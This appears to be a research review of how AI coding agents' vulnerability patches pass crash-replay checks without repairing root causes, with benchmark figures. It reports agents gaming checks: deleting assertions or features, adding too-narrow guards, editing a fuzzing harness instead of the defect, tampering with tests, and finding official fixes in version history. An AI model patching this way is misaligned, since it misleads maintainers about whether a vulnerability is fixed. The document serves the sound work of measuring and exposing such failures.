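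All of these rates come from SEC-bench's replay check. The system replays its own crashing variants before it submits a patch, but they don't affect the score, and no test checks that the software still works. The agent's type check for CVE-2022-1276 would count as a successful fix. The ablation therefore shows that runtime evidence helps a small model stop crashes, but not that the model repairs more root causes. On PatchEval, a benchmark of Go, Python and JavaScript vulnerabilities that uses tests, the full system solved 73.8% of tasks, compared with 37.4% for the best of three general agents. That is better evidence for the system as a whole, though it doesn't isolate the effect of comparing runs.

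### When a local check is the right fix

A patch's location is evidence about its quality but doesn't determine it, because a fix at the crash site can be entirely correct. If `write_quoted` enlarged the buffer whenever it ran out of room and passed the new address back, every field would be written correctly, even though `quoted_size` would still return too small a number.

The crash site is often also where the program should have made a check. If a length comes straight from a file and the crashing function is the first to use it, that function may be responsible for rejecting bad values. Wang and colleagues counted 85 bounds checks, the most common type of fix, among the 248 patches by Kumushi and Codex that reviewers rated as root-cause fixes. Another 42 enforced a rule between a function and its callers, such as how to handle a null result.

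Two patches on the same line can differ in whether they fix the root cause. After certain errors, the XML library libxml2 points its reading position at an empty string. A second function then moves the position back by one, to before the start of the string, and a third crashes when it reads there. Codex and Kumushi both patched the second function. Codex made it return early if the parser had already recorded the end of the input, but the bug can still occur if the step back happens before then. Kumushi limited the step so the position can never move before the start of the buffer. The reviewers called Kumushi's patch a root-cause fix and Codex's a symptom fix.

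A local check enforces a real contract if it covers every way the bad value can cause harm and the program behaves correctly whether or not the check triggers. Kumushi's limit in libxml2 protects the position in every parser state. The type check in mruby covers only one of several routines, and it lets wrong arguments through whenever the first argument is an array.

A check that doesn't repair the defect can still be useful while developers prepare a proper fix. *CodeMechanic* generates such checks deliberately. Its model identifies the pointer involved in an out-of-bounds access and the limits of the buffer, and the system compares these with the sanitizer's record of memory. It then inserts a guard just before the access, which terminates the program if

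    pointer < start of buffer  or  pointer + size of access > end of buffer

A guard at the crash site ends the run before the invalid memory access happens, so an attacker can still stop the program but can no longer use that access to corrupt memory. Because the program does not continue with altered data, the guard's effects are easier to predict than those of an open-ended patch. The guard does not cover use after free, since a program usually has no reliable way to tell whether a block has been freed.

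Whether the guard is worth adding depends on which inputs can trigger it. If only malformed files do, ordinary users lose little. In the table code, any field that contains a quote mark could trigger it, so the stopgap would make the program fail on legitimate data.

Some of these guards are permanent repairs. The system's developers manually compared the plausible patches for 101 real bugs with the maintainers' fixes. Although the system could edit only the crash site, it produced 3.4 times as many patches equivalent to those fixes as PatchAgent and about 4.3 times as many as San2Patch. The maintainers had evidently fixed a fair number of these overflows with a local check.

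A valid fix can also go somewhere other than where the developers put theirs, and the developers' location is sometimes wrong. In the bytecode-shift bug, the official fix is inside the faulty compiler function. Codex put its check in the code that calls that function, and reviewers still accepted it as a root-cause repair. Shen and colleagues found a commit in the graphics library Skia that a widely used dataset lists as the fix for a heap overflow, but it only deletes a macro, which changes how the fuzzer's input is decoded. The old reproducer no longer triggers a crash, but the overflow remains.

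The 64% figure from SEC-bench therefore counts patches in suspicious places, some of which may be correct. Finding out how many are wrong requires testing how the patched programs behave.

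## Ways a patch can stop the crash without repairing the defect

A wrong patch that passes a replay of the crashing input usually either adds a check that covers too few inputs or changes how the program handles valid inputs. Less often, it enlarges a buffer, cuts a loop short, or removes whatever reported the failure. The type of mistake determines which further test would expose it.

### Guards that cover too little

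One of the PatchBench tasks is a buffer overflow in RDKit, a chemistry library. Codex's patch resized one vector just before the write that overflowed it. Shen and colleagues found that other crashing inputs carried the same malformed values into other arrays, which the patch did not change. Like the type check in mruby, this patch passes a replay but fails on reproducer variants.

A guard can also be in the right place but have too weak a condition. Team Atlanta describes agents that tried to prevent oversized allocations by checking how much input remained, but with a threshold so loose that huge allocations still passed. In a Wireshark bug, many agents kept using `tvb_reported_length` to size a buffer operation. That function returns the length declared in the network packet, which an attacker controls, so a check based on it gives no protection.

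Some guards look sound but may disappear when the compiler optimises the program. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe one in the LLVM compiler project, where adding a size to an offset could exceed the largest 64-bit number. Simplified, the patch reads:

```c
if (Size > 0) {
    int64_t End = Offset + Size;
    if (End > Offset)
        return range(Offset, End);
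}
```

On most machines the overflowing sum would wrap around to a negative number, and the inner comparison would detect the overflow. But C++ does not define the result of signed overflow, so the compiler may assume it never happens. Since `Size` is positive at that point, `End > Offset` would then always be true, and the compiler may delete the comparison. The patch passed the replay and LLVM's existing tests but failed the developer's test. The developers' fix calls a function that adds two numbers and reports any overflow.

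### Guards that reject too much

The PHP patch that refused `range(9.9, '0')` shows the opposite fault, a check broader than the defect. *CodeMechanic* contains a more extreme case, one of its crash-site guards, for which the model took the end of the buffer `s` to be `s + i`:

```c
if (&s[i] < s || &s[i] >= (char *)s + i) {
    exit(0);
}
```

If `s` holds single bytes, `&s[i]` and `s + i` are the same address, so the condition is true for every value of `i`. The program exits with code 0 whenever it reaches this line, so no reproducer variant can crash at the guarded access, and a replay records a clean run. The system accepted the range because it lay inside the real buffer. Only an ordinary input that should work would expose the mistake.

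Milder versions are harder to notice. Team Atlanta found agents that added a correct null check but followed it with an early return, which skipped processing the program still needed. In the manual audit for *CodeMechanic*, four of PatchAgent's 36 plausible patches and six of San2Patch's 45 silently discarded or truncated malformed input instead of reporting an error.

Over-broad checks were less frequent than narrow ones among the failures that Shen and colleagues inspected.

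### Deleted and altered functions

nDPI is a library that identifies the applications behind network traffic. Buttercup stopped an overflow in it by deleting the entire block that extracts metadata from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. The copying operations that overflowed no longer run, so the original reproducer and any variant that relies on them come out clean. A comparison of the library's output on ordinary TLS traffic would show that the feature has gone.

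Deleting code can be the right repair. Removing the second of two `free` calls fixes a double free, and Zhang, Park and colleagues note that several of the planted AIxCC bugs were backdoors that only needed deleting. But they also describe a systemd patch that introduced a leak by removing a call to the memory-freeing function `mfree`.

Many patches keep the feature but change its results. Zhang, Park and colleagues found one in libavif, an image library, that produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The patch mishandled the neighbouring pixels that colour conversion depends on there. In Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, a patch rewrote relative symbolic links as absolute paths during extraction, when it should only have checked whether a link led outside the permitted directory. The projects' functional tests covered neither behaviour.

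A patch can even stop every known variant of a crash without repairing the defect. Assimp, which loads 3-D models, had a loop that skipped invalid faces without advancing a counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow, but the function then returned a mesh with a different layout and number of faces.

Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and every one was wrong. Fifteen, like the Assimp patch, changed the wrong layer of the program and preserved or introduced bad behaviour. The other three rejected valid input.

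### Larger buffers and loop limits

For out-of-bounds accesses, Yu, Shi and colleagues often found patches that allocated far more memory than the program needed instead of calculating the right size or correcting the index. In the comma-separated-table code, a field of length *n* with *q* inner quotes needs *n* + 3 + *q* bytes. If a patch allocates `strlen(s) + 64`, the buffer is large enough for up to 61 inner quotes and overflows at 62. Replaying `a"b` cannot trigger this overflow, and a fuzzer triggers it only if it happens to build a field with at least 62 inner quotes.

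A generous allocation can still be correct if there is a reason it is large enough for every input. For example, `2 * strlen(s) + 3` wastes memory on most fields, but each character becomes at most two bytes, so this size is enough for any field.

If a program reads past the end of an allocated block, enlarging the block can hide the error. Team Atlanta describes a patch that doubled an allocation, after which the program silently read garbage. AddressSanitizer reports nothing because the address is now inside a valid block. Detecting the error would require a sanitizer for uninitialised memory or a check of the program's output.

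A patch can also stop a program from hanging without repairing the defect, by limiting the number of loop iterations. Some AIxCC reproducers made the Java libraries PDFBox and POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, run until the fuzzer's time limit expired. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that agents commonly responded with a hard-coded cap on iterations, which left the cause of the endless loop in place. A cap of 10,000, for example, would end the reproducer's run in time, but it would also cut off a legitimate document with 10,001 elements. Atlantis avoided this problem in PDFBox by recording visited nodes, which distinguishes a cycle from a long document. A test suite exposes a bad cap only if it includes a valid file large enough to exceed it.

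### Changes to whatever reports the failure

An assertion is a line that states a condition the programmer expects to hold and aborts the program if it does not. Fuzzers count the abort as a crash, and 40 of the 209 bugs in PVBench, the benchmark that Yu, Shi and colleagues built, are failed assertions. Patches for these bugs often deleted the assertion or changed a variable just before it so that the condition came out true. An invented example of the second method is:

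```c
if (count > max) count = max;    /* added by the patch */
assert(count <= max);
```

The abort can no longer happen, but the program continues with a count that may not match its data.

Yu, Shi and colleagues group these edits with the oversized allocations as "check circumvention". They found 172 cases among 1,702 patches (10.1%) that had passed the replay, the existing tests and the developer's test, but they do not give separate totals for assertions and allocations. A developer's test typically checks the result for one or a few inputs, and removing an assertion may not change that result. Sometimes the assertion itself is wrong and deleting it is the right repair, so a reviewer has to decide whether the asserted condition should hold.

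In Java, an out-of-bounds array access raises an exception instead of corrupting memory, and the fuzzer reports the exception if nothing catches it. *PatchIsland* shows a patch by Atlantis that wraps a call to a JSON parser in an exception handler and returns null when the parser fails. The bug remains in the parser, and the calling code must now handle a null result. *PatchIsland* reports that such patches appeared mostly where functional tests were missing. In the AIxCC final, one of Atlantis's 28 patches for planted vulnerabilities was plausible but wrong. Ten of its 14 patches for other bugs were wrong; the organisers had not planted those bugs and so had written no tests for them.

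In at least one documented case, a repair tool edited the fuzzing harness instead of the defective code. The video library libavc had a heap overflow in its decoder. PatchAgent replaced a harness line that recorded the size of each output buffer with one that computed a different size for the allocation. The reproducer no longer triggered the failure, but the library was as vulnerable as before. *CodeMechanic*, which reports the case, gives no rate for such edits. Replaying the reproducer through the original harness would catch this one.

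The crudest patch would check for the reproducer itself, for instance by making `quote_field` return early when the field is exactly `a"b`. None of the reviews described here documents one. The nearest case is another faulty guard in *CodeMechanic*. That guard contains the literal memory address `0x61d00000d1f0`, copied from the debugger, although the prompt prohibited absolute addresses. Such a guard can pass a replay, but in another run the buffer may be somewhere else and the bug may still be exploitable. Wang and colleagues also label three Codex patches "trigger blocks", narrow edits that stop the observed failure without enforcing a general rule.

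The reviews also don't describe any patch that disables a sanitizer or changes a build flag. Both are possible, and some repair systems forbid such edits, but this shows only that their designers foresaw the risk. The lack of reported cases is also weak evidence that agents don't try this, because the reviewers mostly read finished patches. A grader that rebuilds the project with its own scripts cancels any change the agent made to the build commands, so the attempt would appear only in the agent's log.

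### How often each kind occurs

Four groups of researchers have sorted sizeable sets of wrong patches. Each set had already passed different checks.

| Reviewers | Patches examined | Checks they had passed | Kinds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 81 by Codex | Replay | 41 incomplete local guards |
| | 87 by Claude Code | Replay | 47 incomplete local guards |
| | 72 by OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | Replay | 39 incomplete local guards |
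| Team Atlanta | 145 from ten combinations of agent and model | Replay, existing tests | 55 altered or broken functions, 38 treated symptoms, 28 weak guards, 15 wrong functions or types, 15 wrong security strategies, 4 disputed |
| Yu, Shi and colleagues | 1,250 from three systems | Replay, existing tests | 680 violated specifications, 515 wrong root causes, 55 poor coding practices |
| Wang and colleagues | 57 by Codex and Kumushi | Replay, existing tests, 12 hours of fuzzing | 20 guards at the crash site, 9 guards further downstream, 8 masked values, 8 that tolerate a corrupt state, 12 others |

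Incomplete local guards make up just over half of the failures for all three agents that Shen and colleagues analysed. Team Atlanta and Yu, Shi and colleagues found that changes to what the program does were the largest group. The reviewers selected and labelled the patches differently, so this difference doesn't show that agents behave differently on the two sets of bugs. Yu, Shi and colleagues examined patches that had failed a developer's test, and most of those tests check for an expected result, which makes them well suited to catching altered behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked only whether a patch addressed the root cause, so their categories don't include patches that fix the cause but break another feature.

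Team Atlanta allowed more than one label per patch, so its six counts add up to 155 labels rather than 155 patches. Yu, Shi and colleagues labeled a failing patch as having the wrong root cause whenever it changed a different function from the developers' fix, so this label describes the patch's location better than it describes the agent's reasoning.

Repeated attempts at the same bug inflate some totals. Team Atlanta's 145 patches cover 34 vulnerabilities, because several agents often made the same mistake. For one bug in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents limited a dangerous kind of remote look-up to a list of permitted protocols, when the correct fix was to disable the look-up. Ten combinations of agent and model attempted each bug, so two bugs could account for all 15 patches with the wrong security strategy. PVBench has up to 30 patches per bug.

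The 172 check circumventions affect another of the study's results. Yu, Shi and colleagues report that repairs to failed assertions were rarer than other repairs, but those that passed the basic tests were more likely to pass the developers' tests as well. However, a patch that deletes the assertion can also pass the developers' tests, so these repairs may be less reliable than they appear.

### Exploitation, poor diagnosis or habit

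Shen and colleagues write that agents "exploit benchmark structures" when they patch functions on the crash stack. The locations of the patches and the tests they fail are enough to establish oracle overfitting, but not to explain why the agent wrote the patch. An agent might write a superficial guard because it expects a replay to be the only check, because it has misunderstood the cause, or because defensive checks are common in the human code it learned from.

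The form of a patch is weak evidence of which explanation is right, because tools that cannot have any of these motives produce the same forms. In *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined systems such as VulnFix, which derive patches from logical constraints, and found that they also added `if` conditions that made the vulnerable code unreachable and left the patch invalid. Human developers write incomplete fixes as well. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three in well-known Python projects. One of these, in PyYAML, a library that reads configuration files, left a way for attackers to run code.

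An agent's log is better evidence. In the libxml2 bug, where the parser's reading position moved to before the start of a string, the sanitizer's report named the file that contained the string. According to Wang and colleagues, Codex never opened the function in that file that had set the position. It searched the code for `input->cur -=`, found a single match, and concluded that the bug existed only there, which is a mistake in diagnosis. In mongoose, an embedded web server, the report was misleading. The project merges its source into one large file, but line markers in it make the sanitizer name the original files, so agents patched those and missed the merged one. The loop limits may have a similar explanation, because a timeout report gives very little information about where the fault is.

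In the libsndfile case, Codex stated the correct condition before it settled for bounds checks inside the loop, so poor diagnosis explains this patch less well. Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to unrelated code that Codex read in between. A preference for local checks would fit the log equally well, and nothing in their account suggests that Codex was thinking about the grader.

Yu, Shi and colleagues found that patches for null-pointer and stack-overflow bugs failed the developers' tests especially often. They suggest this may be because both kinds of bug have a standard fix, a null check or a bounds check, that a model can apply out of habit without understanding the fault.

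Researchers have had more success finding exploitation in logs from general programming tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an automated review of agents' actions that searched for tampering with tests or the grading harness, overfitting to visible tests, and patches written with the evaluator in mind. In an environment hardened against shortcuts, runs with any of these behaviours succeeded less often than average. Runs with evaluator-aware patches succeeded 56.4% of the time, 3.6 points below the overall rate. Shortcuts may not have worked there, or agents may have tried them mainly on tasks they were already failing. Neither explanation shows how common such behaviour is in crash repair.

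Experiments could show more directly why agents write guards at the crash site. If an agent still writes one after being told the root cause, poor diagnosis is not the reason. If it writes more guards when told that the patch will be tested only by replaying the reproducer than when told to expect hidden variants and output checks, it is responding to the oracle, although the stricter prompt might also make it investigate more carefully. If it writes the same guards when there is no reproducer and no test to pass, habit is the most likely cause.

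Existing comparisons resemble some of these tests but change several things at once. Kumushi, with its list of likely fault locations, produced seven crash-site guards among its 152 plausible patches, while Codex produced 13 among 153. The difference could be due to chance, and the two prompts also differed in other ways. The additional wrong patches that Le and colleagues saw when they supplied Go reproducers are just as ambiguous. The agent may have fitted its patches to the reproducer, or the reproducer may have helped it find shallow fixes for bugs on which it had previously made no progress.

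## How many accepted patches are wrong

Researchers estimate how many accepted patches are wrong by applying a stricter check to patches that passed the usual ones. The share that fails is the false discovery rate, which estimates *w*/(*c* + *w*) from the earlier calculations. Most published rates lie between about a sixth and a half.

| Study | Bugs | Tools and models | First check | Stricter check | Wrong |
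|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Shi and colleagues | 209 in C/C++ | Three tools with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Replay, existing tests | Developer's test | 42.3% |
| Le and colleagues | 112 in C/C++, Go and Rust | OpenCode with three Claude models | Replay | Developer's test | 32.7–43.7% |
| Zhang, Park and colleagues | 63 planted in C and Java | Claude Code and MultiRetrieval with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Replay, existing tests | Expert review | 37.7% and 45.6% |
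| Zhang, Park and colleagues | AIxCC final | Atlantis and Buttercup | The teams' own checks | Competition scoring | 16% and 21% |
| Team Atlanta | The same 63 | Four agents with five models of early 2026 | Replay, existing tests | Manual review | About 20–40% |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 in C/C++ | 11 agents | Replay | Variants, tests, comparison of outputs | 45% on average, 39% for the best |

The percentages in the last row follow from the published pass rates.

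### Developer's tests in PVBench

Yu, Shi and colleagues built PVBench from bugs reported over ten years in 20 popular projects. They included a bug only if it had a build script, a reproducer, an existing test suite and a developer's test. They excluded fixes that also added a feature, because a test of the new feature would fail any patch that only repaired the old code.

PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent were each run with two models, five times per bug. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the replay and the existing tests, 1,250 failed the developer's test. The failure rate was about 40% for PatchAgent and nearly 50% for San2Patch. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 32.3%, but only 29.0% of its runs produced a patch that passed those first checks, compared with 83.5% for PatchAgent with the same model. Its failure rate may be lower because it produced no passing patches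 for the harder bugs, where other tools produced wrong ones.

The wrong patches were concentrated in certain bugs, so when one tool's accepted patch is wrong, a second tool's will often be wrong too. For 28.2% of the bugs, every accepted patch failed the developer's test, whichever tool or model wrote it. For 31.1%, every accepted patch passed. Another 34.0% had some of each, and the remaining 6.7% had no accepted patch.

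This clustering also makes the overall rate less precise. If the patches for each bug were either all correct or all wrong, the 42.3% would be based on about 195 independent cases, and its margin of error would be about seven percentage points instead of two.

### Expert review of the AIxCC bugs

Zhang, Park and colleagues had two experts check the patches that Claude Code and MultiRetrieval wrote for the 63 planted AIxCC vulnerabilities. They report that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57. These totals appear to count vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, since Claude Code's 53 is the sum of the 20 wrong patches and the 33 vulnerabilities it repaired correctly. Each agent ran three times on each vulnerability, and the results combine those runs. If one correct patch in three runs counted as a success, the error rate for a single run was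 probably higher.

The error rates of 16% for Atlantis and 21% for Buttercup come from the competition's scoring, and these were two of the more accurate teams. Only 23.3% of FuzzingBrain's patches were accurate, and Theori's rate was not much better, mostly because of bursts of wrong submissions on a few challenges. Across all seven teams, the published figures add up to 99 correct patches out of 202, so about half of the scored patches were wrong.

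Team Atlanta used the same 63 vulnerabilities for its 2026 test. Its reviewers called a patch wrong if it stopped the crash but introduced a new bug or unexpectedly changed what the program does. A second reviewer checked 456 of the 630 final patches. The 145 patches in the wrong group include four that the reviewers could not agree on and described as reasonable but imperfect.

### PatchBench

PatchBench starts from ARVO, a collection of reproducible bugs in open-source C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues kept bugs whose fix is outside the crash stack and prepared each one as follows:

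1. They reversed the developers' fix to obtain a change that puts the bug back.
2. They searched the project's history for the newest version where that change still worked. The program had to compile, crash with the same error, and stop crashing once they reapplied the fix.
3. They renamed variables and restructured the code around the bug, so that the old fix no longer applied.
4. They wrote a reference patch by hand. If the published fix had missed the cause, they dropped the bug.

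They also required a working fuzzer and a unit-test suite, which left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

On average across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% also stopped its variants and preserved the program's behaviour. Replaying only the original crash overstated success by a factor of 1.83. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent, the two rates were 97.2% and 59.2%. On 67 of the tasks, every agent failed.

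Replay results were also a poor way to rank the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the crashes and solved 42.3% of the tasks, while OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped 77.9% of the crashes but solved slightly more tasks, 44.1%.

Shen and colleagues found by manual review that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed all these checks, about nine patches, still left part of the root cause in place. Counting them, about 43% of the Codex patches that stopped the crash were wrong, up from 39%.

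### Whether a safe patch can be wrong

These rates depend on what counts as correct, and the bug in PHP's `range()` shows why people disagree. The function returns a list of numbers or letters between two endpoints. It gives each endpoint a type code, 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. In simplified form, the faulty code is:

```c
if (start >= 6 || end >= 6) {        /* at least one looks like text */
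    if (start + end < 12)            /* meant to catch mixed types   */
        goto handle_as_numbers;
    /* otherwise read both endpoints as strings */
}
```

The sum is supposed to detect when one endpoint is not a string. It fails for a float and an array because their codes, 5 and 7, add up to exactly 12. The function then reads the float as a string and crashes. According to the title of the developer's test, `range(9.9, '0')` crashed too, so the function evidently also gave the code 7 to a one-digit string.

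The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each code, so mixed pairs now go to the numeric branch. Their test requires `range(9.9, '0')` to return the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The repair tool instead added the strings-only check described earlier, just before the string access, and its patch fails that test.

This patch is arguably wrong because PHP's documentation allows the call, so scripts that use it are valid, yet they still don't work after the patch. Le and colleagues go further and argue that a patch that stops the reproducer from crashing but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it hides the vulnerability.

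That last argument does not apply here, because the tool's check prevents the invalid read and breaks nothing that worked, since `range(9.9, '0')` crashed before the patch. Someone running a public web server would be better off with the patch. It is a sound mitigation but an incorrect repair, so whether to count it as wrong depends on which of these the user wanted.

Other cases are even closer. A program could crash Python's interpreter by deleting the list of fields that every syntax-tree object needs and then creating such an object. The developers changed the creation step to require the list. The tool's patch failed the developer's test. It made a later function report an error when the list was missing. Both versions reject the program, but Yu, Shi and colleagues count the tool's patch as wrong because it still allows the invalid object to exist, which could cause problems elsewhere.

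The share of accepted patches that are wrong depends heavily on how correctness is defined. If a PatchBench patch only has to stop every known variant of the crash, about 16% of Codex's crash-stopping patches are wrong instead of 39%. In PVBench, the largest group of failures is the 680 patches that changed the right code but violated the program's specification, as the PHP patch did. Counting them all as correct would lower the rate from 42.3% to about 19%, but that is too generous because some of them may have broken working features. Counting the 172 patches that passed the developer's test by circumventing a check as wrong would raise the rate from 42.3% to about 48%.

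A developer's test can also reject a correct patch. One test for Exiv2, an image-metadata library, requires the exit code 253 and the exact text of the program's messages, so a patch that made the program refuse the malformed file with a different message would fail. Yu, Shi and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failures into kinds of mistake, but none of their categories covers correct patches that the test rejected, so the number of such patches is unknown.

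They also compared the 1,702 passing patches with the developers' patches and judged 74.4% to be equivalent. Of the rest, 172 were circumventions, and most of the others were functionally correct but slower or harder to maintain. Passing a developer's test is therefore good evidence that a patch is correct, while failing one is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

Grading can add its own errors. In Fiber, a Go web framework, Claude Code fixed a bug correctly and extended an existing test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test, so when the grader tried to add their version, the two edits conflicted and the grader recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found that such conflicts could affect about 32% of cases in a full run. Their grader now restores the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

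### Newer models

Le and colleagues tested three Claude models on their 112 bugs, using the same agent and prompt for each. The prompt included the build and test commands but not the reproducer.

| Model | Crash stopped | Developer's test passed | Crash stopped but test failed | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 | 43.7% |
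| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 | 32.7% |

Le and colleagues conclude that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but improve only marginally on the developers' tests. The figures support this only for the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, which stopped eight more crashes but had only five more patches pass the developers' tests. Opus 4.7 then stopped another six crashes and had 14 more patches pass. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points and the rate of stopped crashes by 12.5, so the gap between them narrowed, though it is still large.

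The comparison is limited because each model ran only once. Opus is also a larger class of model than Sonnet, so the last step reflects size as well as age, and later models may have been trained on more of the published fixes.

PatchBench, which altered its bugs so that models couldn't rely on recall, shows a similar trend. The table compares an older or weaker model with a stronger one from the same company, all run in OpenHands.

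| Models | Crash stopped | Task solved | Share of crash-stopping patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% → 98.1% | 42.3% → 58.2% | 56% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% → 93.0% | 38.0% → 47.9% | 56% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.7% → 77.9% | 31.5% → 44.1% | 46% → 43% |

The two GPT models have almost the same replay results, although the newer one solved 34 more tasks. Replay can't measure further improvement once nearly every patch stops the crash.

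Team Atlanta compared its 2026 results with a 2025 result for Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Correct repairs rose from 33 to about 45 out of 63, and the share of accepted patches that were wrong fell from 38% to about 20% for the best combinations. The 2025 result appears to combine three runs, while each 2026 combination had only one, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

All three comparisons suggest that the share of accepted patches that are wrong is falling, but slowly. If replay is the only check, a developer using a 2026 model on hard bugs can still expect roughly two in five accepted patches to be wrong.

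### Why one average would mislead

Averaging the rates would mix measurements of different things. Patches that have already passed a test suite are less often wrong than patches that have passed only a replay. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Codex and Kumushi, the patches had also survived 12 hours of fuzzing, and reviewers judged that about 19% of them missed the root cause. That is one of the lower rates, but it does not count patches that fix the root cause but break another feature.

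The bugs also differ. PatchBench contains bugs chosen because their cause is hard to find. PVBench and the set by Le and colleagues contain only bugs for which maintainers wrote a test, which favours well-maintained projects and fixes that visibly change behaviour. In AIxCC, experts planted the bugs, and some could be fixed just by deleting code.

*SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on 353 security tasks, reports a much lower figure. Experts judged 8 of 100 patches that had passed its tests to be incomplete. However, experts appear to have reviewed a patch only if two model-based judges had given it clearly different scores. The eight would therefore not include a wrong patch that both judges scored highly, so 8% is best read as a minimum.

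At the other extreme, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports that 26.0% of the patches succeeded. Another 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The remaining fifth presumably closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the program's behaviour, like the PHP patch.

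Wheeler also describes a critical review by Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied exploit. This figure excludes patches that seemed to use the official fix. The two results are compatible, since blocking one exploit is a far weaker requirement than closing every route without side effects. Neither is a false discovery rate, because the 26.0% is a share of all patches, including any that a replay would have rejected, and the 86% is a pass rate on the weaker check.

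### Memorised fixes

Most of these bugs are old, and their fixes are public. A model may have seen a fix in training and reproduce it without working out the cause. The similarity score that Shen and colleagues use to estimate how often this happens, DiffBLEU, compares an agent's patch with the developers' patch in four ways:

    DiffBLEU = 0.3 × matching sequences of code tokens
             + 0.3 × the same, with more weight on keywords
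             + 0.2 × matching control flow around the edit
             + 0.2 × matching data flow around the edit

The score treats added and removed lines separately and ignores comments and message text. A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as memorised. Three researchers labelled 100 patches by hand to set this threshold and another 100 to test it. In the second set, every patch above the threshold was very similar to the developers' patch, as were only 1.1% of those below it.

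On SEC-bench, about 25% of the patches by three agents scored above 0.75. One of these patches, for the image library OpenEXR, has the same guard in the same place as the official fix, with a differently worded error message. When the same models worked without an agent and saw only the faulty code and some definitions, an average of 11% of their patches scored above 0.75. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent's additional context helps the model recall the fix.

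Similarity doesn't prove recall, though. Many memory errors have one obvious repair that competent programmers would write in nearly the same way. An agent can also test and correct its patch, which would bring the patch closer to a good official fix even if the model had never seen that fix. On PatchBench, at most 1.4% of the patches by any of the three agents scored above the threshold. This is consistent with the alterations preventing recall, but the PatchBench bugs are also harder and allow more varied repairs. A fairer test would use altered and unaltered versions of the same bugs.

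*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a newer model. It studies Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of other programs' patches. In a recall test that supplied only the text of each reported issue, the Opus model reproduced 67.0% of the official fixes. During the reviews, its memory of the fix was decisive or appeared in its stated reasons in 107 of 270 cases.

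Memorisation inflates the success rate under every check, since a memorised fix will usually pass the developer's test too, and so it can make wrong patches look rarer than they would be on new bugs. Suppose that 40% of accepted patches are wrong and another 25% are correct only because the model had memorised the fix. If the memorised fixes are excluded, the wrong share rises to 40/75, or 53%. But memorisation cannot explain why so many patches stop the crash but fail the developer's test. As Le and colleagues point out, patches from models that mostly repeated official fixes would pass both checks.

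### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also find the official fix during the task, as Claude Code did in the cases described earlier. This has the same effect on scores as memorisation, but experimenters can prevent it by deleting the version history and disconnecting the network, whereas they cannot remove a fix from a trained model. Looking up a fix also leaves a record in the agent's log, while recall may not.

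Few benchmarks take these precautions. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 and found that six, including SEC-bench and ARVO, supply the full version history, so an agent with a command line may find the later fix there. PatchAgent's benchmark removes the history from the copy that receives the patch but not from the copy that the agent reads. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level, so an agent that can run shell commands can still download pages with a program such as `curl`, even if its web-search tool is turned off.

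The two problems can be hard to separate in published results. On SEC-bench, close matches rose from 11% to 25% when the models gained access to the repository. Unless Shen and colleagues removed the version history for those runs, the agents could have copied some of the matching fixes from it. DiffBLEU compares only the finished patches, so it cannot distinguish a copied fix from a remembered one. Searching the agents' logs for commands such as `git log` would show how many looked at the history.

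## Extra dynamic checks and what each one catches

A replay runs the patched program on a single input. Running it on more inputs exposes many wrong patches that pass the replay. Inputs that crashed the original program show whether the patch fixes the whole defect, and inputs that the original handled correctly show whether the patch broke anything. It is hard to find enough inputs of both kinds and to know the correct result for each.

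### Variants of the reproducer

For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues search for reproducer variants with two fuzzers, which each run on the vulnerable program for ten minutes:

- The directed fuzzer, ConcFuzz, starts from the original reproducer. It makes inputs that follow the same path through the program up to some branch and then diverge, so they tend to stay near the defect.
- The undirected fuzzer is whichever one OSS-Fuzz lists for the harness, such as libFuzzer. It explores the program more widely. A single crashing file can stop such a fuzzer at once, so Shen and colleagues first mutate the reproducer into a starting set of up to ten files.

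The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new variants per bug, and the undirected one found 4. Shen and colleagues sort the inputs by running each one on the vulnerable program and on a copy with their reference patch.

| Vulnerable program | With the reference patch | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error | No error | Reproducer variant |
| No error | No error | Benign input |
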